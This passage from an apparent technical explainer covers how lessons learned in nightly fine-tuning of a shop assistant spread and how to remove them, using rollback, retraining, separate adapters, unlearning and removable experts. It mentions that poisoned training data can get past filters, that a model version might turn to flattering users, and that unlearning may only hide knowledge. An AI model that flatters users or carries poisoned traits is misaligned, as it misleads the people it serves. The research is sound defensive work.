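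Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from adapter training and is not a general property of language models. If that is right, most of the nightly updates in the research literature could still be affected, because they train adapters.

The effect does not seem to grow by itself from one update to the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through repeated rounds in which each model learned from the one before. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. A check on writing quality might therefore catch the worst cases, but not a trait that persists without growing.

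The evidence for this kind of transfer is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model, and results across different models are mixed. In the pipeline of Dennis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training exchanges for a Qwen model, which makes transfer less likely. An agent that learns from its own replies, or from those of its previous version, is closer to the experiments with a shared base model. If one version turns out to flatter its users, the operator would want to find everything that version wrote, including replies about stock levels and delivery times that contain no flattery. The operator can identify those replies only by the model field in the provenance record.

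*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that deliberately poisoned training data can get past data filters, and that adding clean examples weakens the attack only if the defender has enough trusted data.

Subliminal learning is also relevant to how widely an untrusted label should spread. In the cat experiment, the trait came from text in the teacher's prompt and affected output that never mentioned cats. A web page that changes how the assistant behaves might likewise influence its later replies on other subjects. If a system labels only the claims from the page, those replies would still count as trusted. A rule that treats everything earlier in the session as a source would mark them all as untrusted. Nobody has tested this with session logs. A single page also affects far fewer replies than the 10,000 examples in the experiments, so the risk is probably small unless the same text appears in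 many sessions, as the operator's standing instructions do.

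## Removing a bad lesson after training

Suppose the operator checks Harlow's terms, finds that returns close after 30 days, and deletes the record of the wrong web page. The assistant still answers "90 days." Training already used the record to change the weights, and the model does not need the record to produce its answer. Deleting the record only keeps it out of future updates, provided the operator finds every copy.

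### How a deleted lesson comes back

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a loop called backflow, in which a fact in the agent's text memory enters the prompt and shapes a reply, and the reply then goes back into memory or into the next training update. The operator therefore needs to clean both the memory and the weights, because a fact left in memory can return to the weights through training, and a fact left in the weights can come up in a new session, which the system then stores. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu et al., 2026) adds a third route, the agent's tools. The agent may be able to fetch the wrong page again if it is still online, so the operator should also block that page.

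Replay makes the problem worse. Suppose the first update trained on 20 exchanges containing the 90-day claim, and each nightly update after it replays a random tenth of the earlier exchanges for the same number of epochs. About two of the 20 are then replayed each night, so after ten nights the model has trained on the claim about as many times through replay as it did in the first update. A bad lesson can also lead to new ones. Kongsilp's collapsed shopping runs, for example, kept learning almost entirely from failures.

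In Zhang and colleagues' replay method, deleting a stored answer would have no effect because the current model generates new answers. The operator has to remove the question or supply the correct answer.

To break the loop, Wang and colleagues clean the memory before they change the weights. Their system puts the deleted record on a blocklist and follows its links to everything derived from it. It removes items that depend only on that record but tries to preserve those that other records also support. For training data, this rule could keep too much. The summary "The shop's jackets come from Harlow, which accepts returns for 90 days" also draws on the user's message, so it might survive with the error in it. It would be safer to drop the summary and write a new one from the user's message alone.

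### Rolling back or retraining

Suppose the 90-day record entered training on night 10, and the operator discovers it on night 30, before that night's update. Each update continues from the previous night's adapter and adds 50 lessons, so the 20 updates from night 10 through night 29 have added 1,000. Lineage records show that 12 of these derive from the bad lesson.

The fastest remedy is to load the adapter saved after night 9. The operator can also retrain from that adapter, repeating the 20 updates without the bad lesson and its 12 descendants. The table assumes each update takes an hour and a half, about as long as Dennis and colleagues needed for one project.

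| | Roll back to night 9 | Retrain nights 10 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Good lessons lost | 987 | None |
| Bad lessons removed | All 13 | The 13 known ones, but no unlabelled copies |
| Computing time | Minutes | About 30 hours |
| What the operator must have saved | Night 9's adapter and the date of the record's first use | The same, plus every night's training examples and their origins |

The operator can combine the two remedies by serving the night-9 adapter while the retraining runs and keeping the 987 good lessons available as text. If the pipeline merges each adapter into the base model, the operator needs a saved copy of the whole model rather than just the adapter, which takes about 14 gigabytes for seven billion weights at two bytes each. Both remedies fail if the claim entered training before night 10 through another session, because the starting point has then already been trained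 on it.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that a rerun can be exact. The training program logs the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the batch boundaries, and it saves checkpoints that include the optimiser's internal state. To delete a record, the program returns to the last checkpoint before the record's first use and repeats the training with a blank in its place. On three models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, every weight matched that of a separate run that followed the same rule. The log was at most 0.2% of the size of one checkpoint. However, each test ran on a single graphics card with fixed software, and the two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both.

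An operator who only wants to remove a wrong returns policy does not need identical weights. They are more useful for showing an auditor exactly what the deletion did.

The cost of a rerun depends on how early the first bad record appeared. If $m$ bad records sit at random positions in a training run, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

which is half for one record and 95% for 20. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the records from the largest model, the rerun took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. Nightly updates happen in order, so a single bad record costs only the nights since it arrived. Removing a source that has contributed since the first week would mean repeating nearly everything.

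A rerun repeats the training but leaves the recorded sessions unchanged. From the morning after night 10, the shop's staff talked to a model that had learned the 90-day claim, and those conversations supplied the lessons for nights 11 to 29. When the assistant stated the figure from its weights, its reply had no link to the web page, so a search of the lineage would miss it. The model field identifies every reply from the affected versions, but dropping them all would discard the assistant's side of 19 days of work, which is not much better than a rollback. The operator could instead drop the known descendants, search the other lessons for any mention of Harlow's returns, and probe the retrained model on that subject.

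Much of the work of removing a bad lesson comes from training each adapter on top of the last. Dennis and colleagues train a fresh adapter on all the facts collected so far, so an operator using their design could leave the bad records out of the next training run. But training would take longer each night as facts accumulated.

### Keeping each lesson in its own adapter

In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) store each lesson in a separate adapter. After an agent fails a task, it writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done and trains an adapter on them. The base model and earlier adapters stay frozen. When the agent later fails a similar task, a router compares the task's description with the descriptions stored beside the adapters and loads the adapter with the closest match for another attempt.

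The researchers measured the time and storage needed across 130 failures, using a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor. For each failure, writing the examples took 6.8 minutes on average and training took 81 seconds, for a total of just over eight minutes. Each run produced a file of about 85 megabytes. Fifty lessons a night would take nearly seven hours and produce about four gigabytes of files.

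If the operator has recorded which session records went into which adapter, removing a bad lesson should only require deleting the adapter file that holds it. This leaves the other adapters intact, although later lessons may still derive from sessions in which the bad one was active. Deleting a single file can also affect many tasks. With only three adapters, the full method raised success on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for assistants, from 36.4% to 52.7%.

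Separate adapters also appeared to work better than a shared one. In another GAIA experiment, the method fixed 27.7% of the base model's failures, while a single adapter trained on all the lessons fixed 16.7%. The 27.7% overstates the adapters' contribution, because 7 of the 28 repairs came from a last attempt without any adapter. Loading the least similar adapter fixed only 9.6%, less than trying again, so the results depend heavily on which adapter the router picks.

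A request may also need several lessons at once, for example the returns policies of three suppliers. One way to combine them is to merge their adapters:

$$W = W^0 + \lambda \sum_i \Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes to the original weights $W^0$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters (for mathematics, code, general language and medicine) into Llama 3.1 8B. At full strength ($\lambda = 1$), the merged model lost 10.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. At half strength, it lost almost nothing on GSM8K but still lost 6.7 points on HumanEval.

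These adapters teach broad skills, so adapters for single lessons might interfere less. It is also unclear how well a lesson survives at half strength. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K when used alone, so a merged score close to the original gives little evidence about whether the model kept what they taught.

If the adapters were merged by simple addition, an operator who kept the separate files can remove a bad lesson by subtracting its $\lambda\Delta_i$. With other methods, the operator has to merge the remaining adapters again. TIES, for instance, discards small changes and then resolves conflicts where adapters push a weight in opposite directions, so each adapter affects how much of the others remains.

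The operator also has to record which base model each adapter belongs to. One public adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had actually been trained on Llama 3, and including it increased the loss on GSM8K to 21.7 points. After upgrading the base model, an operator would therefore need the stored examples to retrain every lesson's adapter.

### Whether unlearning erases or hides

Unlearning means training a model further so that it stops giving an unwanted answer. It needs no earlier adapter, but the operator must have kept the bad examples, or at least their questions, and a sample of the good lessons to protect. Leaving out a temperature setting, Wang and colleagues minimise

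$$L = L_{\text{keep}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{random}})$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the lessons to keep. The second moves the model's token probabilities $p_\theta$ on the unwanted examples towards those of a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. A simpler method is to raise the loss on the unwanted examples, but Wang and colleagues argue that this tends to produce wrong answers and harm other knowledge.

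Removing a bad lesson can badly damage good ones. Lin and colleagues took models trained on facts about 200 invented authors and tried to remove the facts about ten of them. With one common method, negative preference optimisation, Llama 3.1 8B's word-overlap score on the ten authors fell from 49.8 to 27.0, but its score on the other 190 also fell, from 50.2 to 34.4. In their illustrated example, the model replaced the forgotten fact with a made-up one instead of declining to answer. A shop assistant that unlearned "90 days" could start saying "60 days" in the same way.

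A model may retain the knowledge behind an unwanted answer even after it stops giving that answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. It cites work in which a small amount of later training on related but harmless data brought the knowledge back. *GRIP* (2026) explains one way knowledge can be hidden in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. Unlearning can teach the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge while leaving those experts almost unchanged.

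Some unlearning methods are better at keeping forgotten knowledge from returning. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn five topics and then retrained it on two. On questions about the other three, it answered 3 of 60 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000, so retraining restored little beyond what it directly supplied. In a separate relearning test, an older method intended to resist this kind of recovery let the score on forgotten knowledge rise to 58%.

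Unlearning is hard in a nightly pipeline because every update trains the model further, often on related material. The bad lesson is more likely to return if the bad record is still in the replay store. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single epoch of training on the forgotten examples weakened the unlearning from both its own method and a competing method. The operator should therefore clean the replay store first and keep testing for the old answer after later updates.

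Hiding a wrong returns policy may be enough if the error stays hidden, but hiding a customer's private details is not. For a factual error, the operator can also train the model on the correct answer. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, newer facts often displaced older ones in the model's answers, which suggests that this could work without erasing anything.

### Models that can drop a data source

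Developers can also plan for removal before training starts. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a mixture-of-experts model in which each data source has its own expert. They began with a model trained on public text. The owner of each further source then trained a new expert beside a frozen copy of the public one, so the new expert learned to work with it. For an input $x$, a layer's output is

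$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} \text{softmax}(r(x)_i)\, M_i(x)$$

where $M_i$ is an expert, $r(x)_i$ is the router's score for it, and the sum covers only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Each expert has its own row in the router. To withdraw a source, the operator deletes its expert and that row, and no further training is necessary. Because no other expert learned from the source, its contribution goes completely.

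When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. In a smaller version with four sources, the model that kept its sources apart scored modestly lower than one trained on all the data together, averaging 47.8 across 24 tasks against 51.5, but the second model used about twice the computation. When trained with the same computation but half the data, the second model scored 46.3.

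An operator could imitate this with separate adapters for the staff's own statements, web pages and email. The origin labels would have to be correct before training, and text derived from several sources would have to go in the adapter for the least trusted one. Withdrawing the web adapter would remove the 90-day claim, but also everything true the assistant had learned from the web, including any correct terms from other suppliers.

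*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) divides knowledge by subject instead of source, moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. In a Qwen3.5 model, removing the experts for hazardous biology lowered the score on a test of that knowledge from 80.8% to 32.4%, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 80.1% to 77.2%. A developer can remove a subject without knowing which record taught the model what, but doing so removes true lessons along with false ones. A shop assistant that lost everything it knew about returns would have to look up every supplier's policy again.
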